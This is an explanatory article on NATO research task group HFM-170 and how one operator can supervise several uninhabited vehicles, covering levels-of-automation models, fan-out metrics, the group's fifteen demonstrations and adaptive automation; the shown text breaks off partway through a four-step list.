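# NATO task group HFM-170 and the supervisory control of multiple uninhabited systems

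## Why NATO set up the task group and how it worked

HFM-170 was a NATO research task group that worked from 2008 to 2011 on how one person could direct several uninhabited vehicles at once. An uninhabited vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with no person on board. Eight countries contributed: Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They supplied fifteen "technology demonstrations", which included live flights, laboratory experiments and a few studies that were still unfinished when the group wrote up its work. Leo van Breda of the Dutch research institute TNO edited the final report, which appeared in December 2012.

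HFM stands for Human Factors and Medicine, the NATO panel that set up the group. Human factors is the study of how people use equipment and how to design equipment that suits them. The panel covered the health, protection and performance of military personnel. It was one of several subject panels in NATO's Research and Technology Organisation, through which member countries shared defence research. The organisation had few researchers of its own. National laboratories carried out and paid for the research, while NATO provided the committees, meetings and publications.

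On 1 July 2012 the Science and Technology Organization replaced the Research and Technology Organisation. The group had finished its work by then, but its results were not yet in print, so the final report has a number from the old organisation, while the proceedings of the closing workshop in Prague, NATO's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012), came out in the same month under the new name.

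### The problem

In the 2000s, uninhabited aircraft did little to reduce staffing. A Predator, the best-known American type of the period, needed a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, with more staff supporting them. Researchers wanted one operator to handle several vehicles, but nobody had yet managed this for military use.

More capable automation seemed to be the way to reach this goal, but it changed the operator's job. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the group's report, Draper and van Breda (2012) describe an operator who, instead of steering, checks that each pre-programmed event starts at the right moment and steps in when the mission departs from the plan. They name several known problems with such work. One is the difficulty of staying vigilant in front of a screen on which little happens. Another is brittle automation, which performs well in the conditions its designers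 foresaw but fails abruptly outside them. A third is clumsy automation, which helps when the operator has little to do and demands attention when the operator is busiest.

Draper and van Breda expected the next generation of vehicles to make some choices without operator input and outside any plan agreed beforehand. The operator would then have to judge quickly whether a choice was sound and how it would affect the mission. An operator supervising several vehicles would have to do this repeatedly, for machines in different places and at different stages of their tasks.

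Draper and van Breda saw "a dearth of information" on how to join this kind of automation to human decision-making. They give no figures for the shortage and cite only an earlier NATO review, so the chapter states the problem but does little to demonstrate it. They also argue that design guidelines are most useful before armed forces buy equipment on a large scale, because a control station is expensive to change once it is in service. NATO also had reason to move early because operators from one country would struggle to take over another country's vehicles if each country designed its own way of supervising them.

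The group's ultimate goal was therefore to make NATO operations with highly automated vehicles more successful. Its specific goal was to be a single place in NATO for identifying, ranking and working on the human factors problems of supervising such vehicles.

### Four terms and a scale

In *supervisory control*, a person sets a goal for an automated system, monitors its progress and intervenes when something goes wrong, much as a supervisor does with subordinates. For example, an airline pilot enters a route into the autopilot and then watches the instruments. Similarly, a soldier might mark an area on a map for a ground robot to search and leave the driving to the robot.

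*Situation awareness* is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a driver joining a motorway notices a lorry in the mirror, understands that it is closing in, and expects it alongside within a few seconds. An operator can fail at any one of these steps while managing the others. They may know the position of every aircraft on the display and still miss that two of them will reach the same point at the same time.

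*Workload* is the mental demand a task puts on a person. Many drivers turn the radio down when they look for a house number on an unfamiliar street, which suggests that the demand has gone up. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task they have just done for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The ratings are subjective, so two people can rate the same task quite differently.

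*Adaptive automation* changes how much it does or shows on its own, in response to the situation or the operator's state. For example, a car may hold back a phone call while the driver is braking hard. A military control station might take over routine position reports when its sensors or software detect that the operator is overloaded. This is attractive to a group concerned with several vehicles per person because demand comes in bursts, and automation that helps only during those bursts leaves the operator in charge the rest of the time.

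All four terms leave open how much the machine should do. The usual reference on that point was a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. A level of automation is a position on such a scale. In compact form, their ten levels run as follows:

1. The human does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
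2. The computer helps by determining the options.
3. The computer helps to determine the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and necessarily tells the human what it did.
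8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did only if the computer decides that the human should know.
10. The computer does the whole job if it decides that the job should be done, and tells the human only if it decides that the human should know.

Suppose an uninhabited aircraft is heading towards a newly discovered missile battery. At level 2 the computer lays out possible detours. At level 3 it also recommends one. At level 5 it prepares a detour and waits for the operator's approval. At level 6 it announces the detour and flies it unless the operator objects. From level 7 upwards the operator has no say in this decision, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator learns about it afterwards.

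The difference between level 5 and level 6 may be small with one aircraft, but it matters a great deal with several. If six aircraft each raise a question of this kind every two minutes, the operator faces a new one every twenty seconds on average. If the operator falls behind at level 5, an aircraft stays on its old route towards the battery, whereas at level 6 the computer's choice takes effect, right or wrong, possibly without anyone having looked at it. A higher level can therefore relieve an operator who has too many vehicles, but some of that relief comes from decisions going unexamined. Researchers have criticised the scale on several grounds, but it was still the common starting point when the group began its work.

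### What came before

HFM-170 built on the work of HFM-078, an earlier task group of the same panel. Seven countries formed HFM-078, which spent several years studying the human side of uninhabited military vehicles and published a long review in 2007, *Uninhabited Military Vehicles (UMVs): Human Factors Issues in Augmenting the Force*. The group's members reasoned that such vehicles could multiply the strength of a force, but that no system was truly uninhabited because operators would always be involved in some way. Any gain in strength would therefore depend heavily on how well people and vehicles worked together.

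HFM-170 kept many of HFM-078's topics, including cooperation between crewed and uninhabited vehicles, a flexible level of automation and the best ratio of operators to vehicles. It added more on the control station: aids for switching between tasks and recovering from interruptions, tools that predict the likely effect of an action, and interfaces that accept speech. It also put more weight on mixed groups of vehicles. HFM-170's list has no heading for assessing the operator's functional state (such as fatigue or overload), which HFM-078 had included, although some of the demonstrations dealt with measuring workload and adapting to it.

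The bigger change was that the panel told the new group to collaborate more and put on high-fidelity demonstrations, whereas NATO groups had tended to meet and discuss research papers. Military buyers will want to know whether a control station works when the radio link drops out or a vehicle fails to go where it should, and a review of findings from separate laboratories cannot show that.

### Demonstrations without a budget

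The instruction came with no extra money. Draper and van Breda acknowledge that members had conflicting schedules, that international restrictions limited what they could share, and that each still had to deliver a national research programme. The group therefore built on work the countries had already planned. Each country could put forward at least one demonstration due to take place during the group's lifetime, and the members then looked for ways to join in one another's projects.

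They graded joint work in three steps above a default of none at all:

- **Coordination** meant exchanging information, matching schedules and attending another country's demonstration. Its purpose was to avoid conflict and duplication.
- **Cooperation** meant that countries shaped similar demonstrations to complement each other, for example in the data they collected, while each still ran its own.
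- **Collaboration** meant that two or more countries pooled resources and produced a single joint demonstration.

Each step from coordination to cooperation to collaboration promised more value and took more effort. For example, two countries testing how an operator switches between ground robots could coordinate by sending observers. To cooperate, they might use the same questionnaire so that they could compare results. To collaborate, they would have to design one experiment together and jointly find the people, equipment and time for it.

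At the start, the countries discussed who would join which projects, because the closer forms of joint work need long preparation. The country responsible for a demonstration filled in a small grid showing how much involvement it wanted in each phase (planning and design, execution, and analysis). It presented the grid along with the project's aims and design, and every other country then stated its own interest in the same format. A country could therefore help analyse an experiment's data without helping to design the experiment.

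The grid's three levels are communication, coordination and collaboration, in ascending order, but the group's main diagram uses "coordination" for the lowest level. The introductory chapter prints the grid empty. It reports that some demonstrations drew interest from various countries and others from few or none, but it gives a clear count only for full collaboration. That happened once, between the Netherlands and the United States, in an experiment on listening for targets through a remote vehicle.

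Only one of the fifteen projects was joint, which is few for a group with explicit orders to collaborate. This is perhaps not surprising given the lack of money, and the lower grades had some value of their own. The members met about every six months for three years, or roughly six times, and built each meeting around one or more demonstrations by the host country. Many were live tests with real vehicles in the air, on the ground or on water. The researchers in charge presented the work, could invite specialists, and took criticism from colleagues who had just watched the equipment in use. These colleagues were a more demanding audience than one at a conference session because they could see what a written paper might leave out.

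This arrangement weakened the evidence, however, because the countries chose projects to suit national needs, and the fifteen demonstrations did not share a task, a type of vehicle or a measure of success. The group looked for a common framework only after it had settled the list, so it had to fit the framework to projects already under way or planned. Live trials also tend to be few and expensive. They can show that a system works under realistic conditions on a given day, but they seldom include enough repetitions to measure how much better one design is than another.

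### The fifteen demonstrations

The United States hosted four of the demonstrations and Canada three. France and Sweden had two each, and the remaining four countries one each. Grouped by type, they look like this:

| Type | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Control of one aircraft by several crews | Canada: control hand-off |
| Vehicles moving as a group | Canada: collision avoidance and formation control; France: swarms of uninhabited aircraft |
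| Mission management and teaming in the air | Germany: automation for crewed and uninhabited aircraft working together; United Kingdom: airborne mission management |
| Interfaces and software agents for supervising vehicles | Canada: OmniSense; Sweden: task switching between ground vehicles, and reconnaissance with ground vehicles; United States: MUSCIT (an interface for several aircraft), DELCON (control by delegation), RoboLeader (a software agent as the operator's assistant), and an interface for surface vessels |
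| Sharing of authority or workload | France: authority sharing; Portugal: distribution of workload among several operators |
| Remote sensing | Netherlands: detection of targets by sound |

Three of these relate only indirectly to how many vehicles a person can supervise. In the Canadian hand-off flight, crews passed control of a single uninhabited aircraft between them. The first attempt failed, and they had to try again. The Canadian collision-avoidance project used behaviour-based control to keep robots apart and in formation. Each robot reacted to what was near it by following simple rules, so the operator did not have to steer them away from each other. The British trials tested a concept demonstrator for managing a mission from the air and changing it while it was under way.

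The report's introduction lists fifteen demonstrations by title and host country, and the chapters that follow keep to that number, but the number given in the concluding chapter is fourteen. Fifteen is the better figure because readers can check it against the list.

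## How the group tried to describe the division of work, 2008 to 2010

To compare fifteen such different projects, the group needed a common way to describe how each one divided the work between operator and machine. Christopher Miller of Smart Information Flow Technologies, an American research company, wrote the final report's chapter on this question. He reviews a series of models, most of which fixed a fault in an earlier model but had new faults of their own.

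### One number for many tasks

The ten-level scale, the obvious starting point, gives a whole system one number even though the system performs many tasks. Suppose an uninhabited aircraft holds its course at level 9, where the computer decides whether to report anything, and leaves the release of a weapon entirely to the operator, at level 1. The average is 5, the level at which the computer acts once the human approves, but neither task is done that way. Averaging is also doubtful because, although the levels are in order, nobody has shown that the steps between them are equal.

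The scale also mixes informing, deciding and acting. Levels 2 to 4 are mostly about the options that the computer offers, levels 5 and 6 about who makes the final decision, and levels 7 to 10 about what the human is told afterwards. A designer could change any one of these without changing the others. Sheridan and Verplank's original table had one column for the human's part and another for the computer's, with arrows between them, whereas the shorter list that became familiar describes only the computer's part.

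Sheridan later helped to revise the idea. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each has its own level of automation. For example, when an aircraft meets a missile battery, its sensors may detect the radar unaided and its software may work out the battery's range, while the operator alone chooses the detour and the autopilot flies it. Automation is then high for three functions and low for selecting an action, which is where the operator's attention has to go.

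Four numbers describe the division of work better than one, but each is still an average. On a reconnaissance flight, "selecting an action" covers the route, the camera angle, when to turn for home and much else. Miller and Raja Parasuraman therefore broke the work down further, into subtasks, and asked who performs each one. The result is more accurate, and a designer can use it directly. It is less useful for comparing a swarm of French aircraft with a Swedish ground robot, because the two have different subtasks and the description becomes almost as long as a full account of the mission.

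### Delegation, and a profile with seven dimensions

All these models describe the division of work as if the designer had settled it in advance, but an operator with several vehicles may want to change it from one minute to the next. In an earlier paper, *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller had treated a set of levels as only "a convenient parsing" of the many ways in which people and automation can interact. On that view, the possibilities need not be divided into ten levels or arranged along a single line, and a different division may suit a different purpose.

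Miller preferred delegation, in which the operator hands a task to the automation, with some authority and resources, and chooses how much to hand over. Delegation can vary along three dimensions. *Abstraction* is how general the instruction is. "Search the valley" is more abstract than a list of points to fly through. *Aggregation* is how much equipment the operator commits as a unit, from a single camera to a whole flight of aircraft. *Authority* is what the automation may do without the operator's approval.

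An operator might tell four aircraft to search a valley but insist on approving every route. The instruction is general and the group is large, but the aircraft have little authority. A second operator might give one aircraft an exact route and let it avoid any threat on its own. Judged by authority alone, which is roughly what the ten levels measure, the second operator has automated more, but the first has delegated much more of the planning. The three dimensions describe these differences separately, and they suit a control station such as that of DELCON, the American demonstration of control by delegation.

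They describe only the order the operator gives, though, not the conditions in which the automation has to carry it out or how well it does so. A further model, CLAMP3, added context and performance.

In June 2008, in Stockholm, the group considered a broader model with seven dimensions. The model produces a profile with a separate value for each dimension and does not combine the values into a total.

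Two systems show why that might help. Unattended ground sensors are devices that soldiers leave beside a track to detect footsteps or engines. They need hardly any instruction once they are in place, and one person can watch many of them. RoboFlag is a game of capture the flag in which one player directs a team of five robots against opponents. The robots move, guard and chase, and the player has to redirect them as the game changes. The sensors are far more automated than the robots if the measure is how long a person can leave them alone, but far less automated if it is how much they work out for themselves, because they only detect and report.

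A single score would rank one system above the other, and either ranking would mislead. With a profile, a designer can see that the two need quite different control stations, because the person watching the sensors has to stay alert for a rare alarm, while the RoboFlag player has to grasp a changing situation and give new orders quickly.

Profiling fifteen demonstrations on seven dimensions requires 105 judgements, and the comparison is worth little unless different people would make roughly the same ones. It is also unclear how to rank two profiles when each is higher than the other on some dimensions, although a group that mainly wanted to describe its projects could perhaps accept that.

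### Measuring attention

The two-dimension model, by contrast, kept only quantities that might be measurable. One dimension is *system attentional demand*, the share of the operator's time that a system takes up. The other is *performance scope*, the share of a reference list of tasks that the automation performs. A good system would score low on demand and high on scope.

The formula for demand came from research on robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called it robot attention demand:

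*demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect tolerance)*

Interaction effort is roughly the time a person spends interacting with the robot. Neglect tolerance is how long the robot can then go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. If a robot needs 10 seconds of instruction and then works well for 50 seconds, demand is 10/(10 + 50), or about 0.17. If someone has to steer a vehicle continuously, its neglect tolerance is close to zero and demand is close to 1.

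Inverting the formula gives an estimate of *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate at once. The robot in the example has a fan-out of 60/10, or six. While it works for 50 seconds, the operator can give five others 10 seconds each.

Fan-out is attractive to anyone who wants one operator to handle several vehicles, but it is easy to inflate. Olsen and Goodrich themselves point out that a designer can raise neglect tolerance just by slowing the robot down. Suppose the robot in the example moves at one metre a second and stands still while it receives instructions. It then travels 50 metres after each instruction. At half the speed, the same 50 metres take 100 seconds, and fan-out rises from six to eleven. But the operator still gives six instructions a minute, so the team covers 300 metres a minute in both cases, even with nearly twice as many robots.

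The two quantities also affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts its orders as statements in formal logic. It might run by itself for a long time, but writing the orders could take enough effort to increase demand. They make a similar point about robots that seem highly autonomous only because engineers keep reprogramming them. They think this work counts as interaction, so the robot can really be neglected for only a small fraction of the total time. An armed force would also have to decide whether to count the hours spent planning a mission before take-off.

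Interaction effort grows with the size of the team as well, because the operator has to remember what each robot was doing. If dealing with six robots lengthens each interaction in the example from 10 seconds to 15, fan-out falls to 65/15, a little over four. The task may also limit the number of useful robots before the operator's capacity does. Sending a third robot after two targets gains nothing, and too many robots in one place get in each other's way.

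Interaction effort is also hard to measure, because much of it is thinking, and timing an operator does not show whether they are thinking about a robot or daydreaming. One approach is to give people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and see how much of it they manage. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measured fan-out and the time for which a robot stays active, then used the equation to calculate the effort. If each robot is active for 60 seconds and a person keeps six going, the effort is 10 seconds. This is a sensible way to compare two interfaces, but an effort figure calculated from the equation cannot also be evidence that the equation is right.

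Neglect tolerance can also depend on the user. People who do not trust a robot step in before it needs them, so if researchers measure the time until they step in, the robot appears to tolerate less neglect than it can. System attentional demand, despite its name, then depends partly on the user.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, dealt with some of these faults. They noted that neglect time does not fully account for how well a robot performs while unattended, and they proposed also measuring its average performance over that period. Earlier versions of the fan-out equation already included waiting times, and Crandall and Cummings described three kinds. A robot may perform badly while the operator is fixing the problem, because the operator has not noticed it, or because the operator knows about it but has to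 deal with something else first.

Their experiment used a task in which queues would form easily. Participants sent simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects, and had to find a named city on a map of the United States before a robot could pick up an object. If two robots reached objects at the same time, one had to wait, however good its autonomy, and the simple formula does not account for that delay.

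### The elevator test

Miller tried out the two-dimension model on elevators, which most readers understand better than control stations. In an old manual elevator, an attendant works the doors and the controls and stops the car level with the floor. Automation performs 3.3% of the work on the reference list of tasks in the manual elevator and 80% in the most automated one, so the model gives sensible results for these two cases.

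The next example is an imaginary elevator that teleports its passengers. Someone presses a button and arrives at once. The interaction takes 2 units of time, and there is no journey during which the person could neglect the machine, so demand is 2/(2 + 0), or 1. This is the worst possible score, the same as for a vehicle that needs steering every second, even though this elevator is plainly the best of all.

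The formula gives a machine a lower demand score when its work takes longer, so slow robots score too well and fast machines too badly. One fix is to divide by the manual elevator's total time, 247. Demand then becomes 2/247, or 0.008, which looks far more reasonable.

The repair, however, changes what the number means. The original figure was the share of time a machine keeps its operator busy, so its inverse was the number of machines one person could run. The inverse of 0.008, about 124, is the number of trips one person could start in the time the manual elevator takes to make one, not the number of teleporting elevators one person could run at once. The number of trips may be more useful, but it measures productivity and depends on which old machine is chosen for comparison. If the manual elevator had been half as fast, the new elevator's score would have halved without any change to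 the new elevator.

Performance scope has a similar weakness, because the score depends on which tasks are listed. A system that performs 24 of 30 tasks scores 80%. Adding ten emergency tasks that people still have to do lowers its score to 60%. The percentage also counts closing a door and dealing with a fire as one task each. Experts could conceivably agree on a list for elevators, but a list for uninhabited vehicles would have had to cover aircraft, ground robots and boats, and nobody in the group wrote one.

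The evidence for the model is thin in other ways. The elevator values are one author's estimates, not timings of people using real elevators. Miller also reports a strong correlation of −0.765 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). It compares Miller's own ratings with further informal ratings, so it shows that some opinions line up with others, but not that either set matches what operators do.

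The members never reached a consensus, but they judged the seven-dimension model the most promising. That seems a fair choice for describing such a mixed set of projects, since the model needs no universal task list and does not break down when a machine is very fast. The group did not base this judgement on a test. Crandall and Cummings had asked for more from a set of measures, including some ability to predict what happens when the mission, the surroundings or the team changes. Nobody in the group showed that a system's place in any of these models could predict how well its operator would perform.

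### The later argument over levels

Several years after the group finished, the human factors researcher David Kaber raised the same question of prediction. He questioned how much evidence supported levels of automation and how useful they were in design.

Wickens, who had helped to write the four-function model, defended levels of automation in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). The "stages" in the title are the model's four functions. As automation takes over more of the work, routine performance tends to improve and workload to fall, but people tend to lose situation awareness and to cope worse when the automation fails. Wickens's defence was that a designer who understood this trade-off could choose a level sensibly. He also argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would answer some of Kaber's concerns.

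Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, went further than Kaber. They doubted that the existing data on human performance could support design decisions in complex workplaces, and asked why design guidance still relied so heavily on a model of "questionable predictive value". They also rejected the belief that such frameworks help people design or operate highly automated systems, and wanted designers to consider more ways for people and automation to interact.

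The two sides disagree mainly about how far results generalize. In a laboratory task with one operator and one automated aid, an experimenter can raise the level of automation one step at a time and measure the effect on workload and errors. A control room or a station for several vehicles has dozens of automated functions at different levels, and its operators also deal with procedures, colleagues and interruptions. Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger case for these more complex settings, which are the ones HFM-170 cared about. But Wickens has a point too, because a designer has to decide what to automate, and a rough trade-off may be better than no guidance.

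Despite the argument over levels, researchers in the mid-2020s still commonly use them to describe how people and automation share authority, especially where the share changes during a task. They have also produced many more versions. Some define a level by who has the authority to decide, others by who performs which task, and others by how the human supervises. Two teams that both report "level 4" may therefore mean different things, as two members of the task group might have in 2008.

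## How many vehicles one operator could handle

None of the group's models could predict how many vehicles one operator would manage, so the evidence has to come from operators at work. Several demonstrations provided some evidence, but their results vary considerably. In two of them, operators struggled with as few as two vehicles.

### Trouble with two

In one of the two Swedish demonstrations, operators steered partly autonomous ground vehicles, and two vehicles took all of an operator's attention. By the fan-out formula, an operator who can handle at most two vehicles spends about half their time on each, including the time lost switching between them.

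A model by Cummings and colleagues helps explain why the figure is so low. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes the model as three nested loops. The innermost loop is basic control of the vehicle's motion. The middle loop is navigation, which covers routes, timing and threats to avoid, and the outermost is the mission and the management of cameras and other payload. The innermost loop takes the most attention, so one person can direct several vehicles only if automation handles motion and most of the navigation. Cummings and colleagues thought one person could direct four or five vehicles under those conditions.

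The Swedish operators still had to steer. Steering is also harder to automate on the ground than in the air, because an aircraft in open sky can hold its course for minutes, while a ground vehicle soon reaches an obstacle such as a ditch or a parked car.

The US Navy's demonstration put operators in charge of two uninhabited surface vessels and compared a baseline display with an improved one. The collision rate fell from 67% with the baseline display to 27% with the improved one, and timely reports of alarms rose from 33% to 63%.

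The better display cut the collision rate by about three-fifths, but the rate was still more than a quarter, which is far too high for any vessel. Over a third of the alarm reports were also still late or missing, and the researchers judged the system unsafe even with the better display. *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013) is a later, separate technical report on the project. As its title indicates, the intended use was landing forces from the sea, where other craft are likely to be close by.

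The Navy's figures compare two displays, both used with two vessels, so they measure the effect of the display but not of adding a second vessel. Some of the collisions might have happened with only one vessel.

### When partial autonomy helps

According to the other Swedish demonstration, partial autonomy helps when the operator's task and the automated task depend little on each other.

If a ground vehicle drives itself along a road and its camera turns freely, an operator searching the roadside through the camera can largely ignore the driving. If the camera points only straight ahead, the operator has to know when the vehicle will turn, and will sometimes want it to stop or go back. The operator then has to follow the driving as well as search, even though the vehicle does just as much of the driving. Automating half the work may therefore reduce the demand on the operator's attention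 by much less than half.

American experiments support the same conclusion. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several years of work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, much of it in a simulator with several aircraft. In one experiment, new requests for pictures arrived several times during a mission. Participants first allocated the requests among the aircraft, then changed the routes to match. The researchers set the automation of each job either low, which left more choices to the participant, or high, where the software did many steps.

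Participants finished both jobs faster, on average, when the jobs had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. Participants had reported a fairly low workload, which limited how far the result applied, so the researchers ran another experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. Performance was again better with similar levels, this time across several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about the automation's current setting.

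This result is inconvenient for anyone upgrading a control station, because the natural approach is to automate each function as its software becomes ready, which produces exactly the mixture that slowed people down.

In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, participants supervised either one aircraft or three and planned routes at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they spent time checking an imperfect aid's suggestions. Under Olsen and Goodrich's formula, that checking would count as interaction effort, but a designer who assumes that operators accept the computer's route will leave it out and overestimate how many vehicles one person can handle.

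Porat and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Ruff and others on finding targets with several simulated vehicles. Automation that waited for the operator's consent gave better performance than either manual control or automation that went ahead unless the operator objected. Waiting for consent should produce queues when there are several vehicles, but it still did best, so the arrangement that is fastest in theory is not a safe guide to how many vehicles a person can handle.

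### Four aircraft and the cost of switching

The American demonstrations with aircraft were more encouraging. MUSCIT, part of a five-year Air Force programme that began in 2007, aimed to develop a control station from which one person could direct several aircraft on reconnaissance and close air support (attacks on targets near friendly troops). *Multi-UAV Supervisory Control Interface Technology*, by Patzek, Zimmer and colleagues, describes repeated rounds of design, simulation and flight testing. In the demonstration, one operator handled four aircraft, two of them real and two simulated.

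Combining two real aircraft with two simulated ones was a sensible compromise. The real aircraft were subject to weather, radio delays and equipment faults, and the simulated pair added to the operator's work without the expense and risk of flying two more. But simulated aircraft have only the faults their programmers thought to include, so this mixture was a somewhat easier test than four real aircraft.

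Every added aircraft also costs something when nothing goes wrong, because the operator has to leave one camera picture and make sense of another. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment on this moment, using two aircraft in different places. It compared three ways of changing the view:

- The picture switched at once to the second aircraft's camera.
- The picture faded into a computer-generated landscape, and the view flew out in half a second to a point about 12,000 feet above the second aircraft. It stayed there for two seconds and then took five seconds to fly down into the new camera picture.
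- The view flew out in the same way, but the operator could look around from above with a joystick and chose when to begin the descent.

The slower transitions delayed the new picture by several seconds but helped people decide where to move the camera once the picture appeared. The results also supported letting the operator control the overhead view, although Ruff and Calhoun note that a longer automatic pause might have worked as well.

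The fully automatic transition takes 7.5 seconds, so an operator who visited each of four aircraft once a minute would spend 30 seconds of that minute in transitions. Some of that time is useful because the operator is learning where the next aircraft is, but it leaves only half a minute for looking at the four pictures. Switching abruptly saves time but risks a worse decision afterwards.

### Calling a play

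DELCON had one operator direct four vehicles and tried to reduce the number of separate orders by using "plays", a term from team sports. A play is a prepared task for several vehicles that the operator calls up by name and then modifies. Plays put into practice the delegation that Miller had argued for.

A play for following a lorry could run like this:

1. The operator chooses "follow" and marks the lorry on the screen.
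2. The software proposes a plan. The nearest aircraft with a suitable camera will track the lorry, a second will watch the road ahead, and each gets a route.
3. The operator checks the plan and changes what is wrong with it, perhaps by swapping the second aircraft for one with more fuel or by keeping both away from a village.
4. The operator approves, and the aircraft carry out the plan. If the first loses sight of the lorry behind a hill, the second takes over the tracking.
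5. The lorry stops at a farm. The operator ends the play and calls another to watch the buildings.

The play lets the operator give one order and perhaps one correction instead of writing two routes, pointing two cameras and arranging the handover by hand. Meanwhile, the other two aircraft carry on with something else. The play saves the most work when the prepared plan nearly fits the situation. If the lorry's driver gets out and walks into a wood, and nobody has prepared a play for that, the operator must direct aircraft one by one at the busiest moment of the mission.

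Operators need to be able to switch to finer control. Porat and colleagues cite a study by Calhoun and others in which pilots could move among four modes, from manual control up to plays. The approach looked promising for one person controlling several aircraft, but the pilots wanted more freedom, including the use of several modes within a single task. However, in the experiments on mixed levels of automation, mixtures slowed people down and led to mode errors. It may matter who creates the mixture. An operator who has just taken over one aircraft's camera is more likely to remember that arrangement than one who was given it by a designer, though neither set of results settles this.

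### Swarms, and an experiment with sound

A swarm takes grouping further, with members that coordinate among themselves while a person directs the group. The French demonstration used aircraft. If twenty aircraft respond to a single order to patrol an area, the operator has only one thing to supervise for much of the time, and adding a twenty-first might require almost no extra attention. Supervision becomes harder when one member has to do something different, or when the operator cannot tell why the group has moved to one side of the area.

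A group of vehicles that organises itself can still keep its supervisor busy. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Cummings and others in which one person supervised a decentralised network of different kinds of vehicle while an automated planner produced new plans at one of three rates. The planner found routes faster than a person could, but the operator still had to deal with its plans, and rapid replanning could raise the operator's workload and ultimately worsen the whole system's performance.

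The joint Dutch-American experiment instead concerned how close an operator feels to one distant vehicle. Participants listened for targets through the vehicle and identified them better with 3D audio. This reproduces sound over headphones so that it seems to come from a particular direction, as it would for someone standing where the vehicle is. 3D audio could make the time an operator spends on each vehicle more productive. The experiment does not show that anyone could supervise more vehicles, and hearing sound from several places at once might well be confusing.

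### Fifteen aircraft or three

The number of vehicles one operator could handle depends heavily on the job. Porat and colleagues ran a series of studies with experienced operators in a simulated control room and concluded that one operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but control only three. Supervising meant monitoring the health of the aircraft, such as the state of the engine and the communications, while controlling meant managing the mission and the payload.

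The five participants in the first study were reserve soldiers with four to seven years' experience of military uninhabited aircraft. Each began by monitoring five aircraft, using a paper checklist and a screen that showed one aircraft at a time. For each aircraft, they compared 13 health readings with the permitted values, which changed with the stage of flight, and checked its position against its route on a map. These checks took five minutes per aircraft, or 25 minutes for a full round. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators were exhausted within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

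The researchers then showed all five aircraft on the screen together and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. The time per aircraft fell to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults early, after five seconds on average. The results were much the same with ten aircraft. A full round of ten would still have taken 20 minutes, so the early detection came from the markings, which let operators see that an aircraft had a fault before they reached it in the round.

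Neither change helped them find the source of a fault or notice that an aircraft had left its route. For the next version, which went up to 20 aircraft, the researchers sorted the readings into four groups and removed the position readings. The rise in the number of aircraft therefore came partly from narrowing the operator's job. Practice may also have contributed, because the same five people took part in every condition, at least a month apart.

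A single maximum for one operator would have to cover both the 15 and the three, even though both figures came from the same laboratory and the same sort of expert. The task group's demonstrations differed far more. Some operators steered while others called plays, and the interfaces ranged from a deliberately plain baseline to equipment that a programme had worked on for years. The standard of success also varied. Two surface vessels were too many if the operator had to avoid collisions, while a flight with four aircraft can count as a success because the operator completed the mission.

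The favourable results are also weaker evidence. The flight with four aircraft shows that one operator can handle that many, but not how much better the same operator would have done with two. The Navy's comparison had a discouraging result, but it measured the size of the display's effect, which a designer can use.

Some researchers doubt that the number of vehicles per operator is the right target. Porat and colleagues quote Hancock and others, who thought designers could enable one person to control several aircraft but should not. John Senders replied that handling more than one machine was useful and practical with suitable displays, but added that the ratio of aircraft to operators becomes irrelevant if the whole team is treated as one flexible system.

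Porat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing single operators with teams controlling the same number of vehicles, first aircraft and then ground vehicles. Teams generally did better, but a single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because a team then had to spend effort on coordination. For example, one person should probably handle two cameras on the same street, but not two cameras in different towns.

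### The question in 2025

How many surface vessels one operator could handle was still under study more than a decade after the Navy's demonstration. *User Interface and Watchstation Improvements Required for Multi-vehicle USV Operations* (Schmidt and Bergeron, 2025) reports on a project at the University of New Hampshire's centre for ocean mapping. The title suggests that running several vessels at once still required changes to the interface and the operator's watchstation.

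The project set out to test ideas about safety and operators' mental load, as the Navy had, but also about endurance, maintenance, field support and refuelling. Operator-to-vehicle ratios rarely include those last items. A better display may let one person watch four vessels instead of two, but people are still needed to refuel and repair all four.

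## Adaptive automation and the later NATO work on human-autonomy teaming

The number of vehicles one operator can handle also changes during a mission. An operator who has watched four aircraft comfortably for an hour may be overloaded for three minutes when two of them find something at the same time. Adaptive automation is meant to help during these short periods of overload.

### Adapting the display

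The Canadian chapter on OmniSense, a display that uses sight, sound and touch, describes adaptation as a loop of four steps:

1. The software assesses the situation, such as how many aircraft need a decision and how soon.
2. It assesses the operator, perhaps from heart rate or slow responses.
3. It changes the display or the amount of automation.
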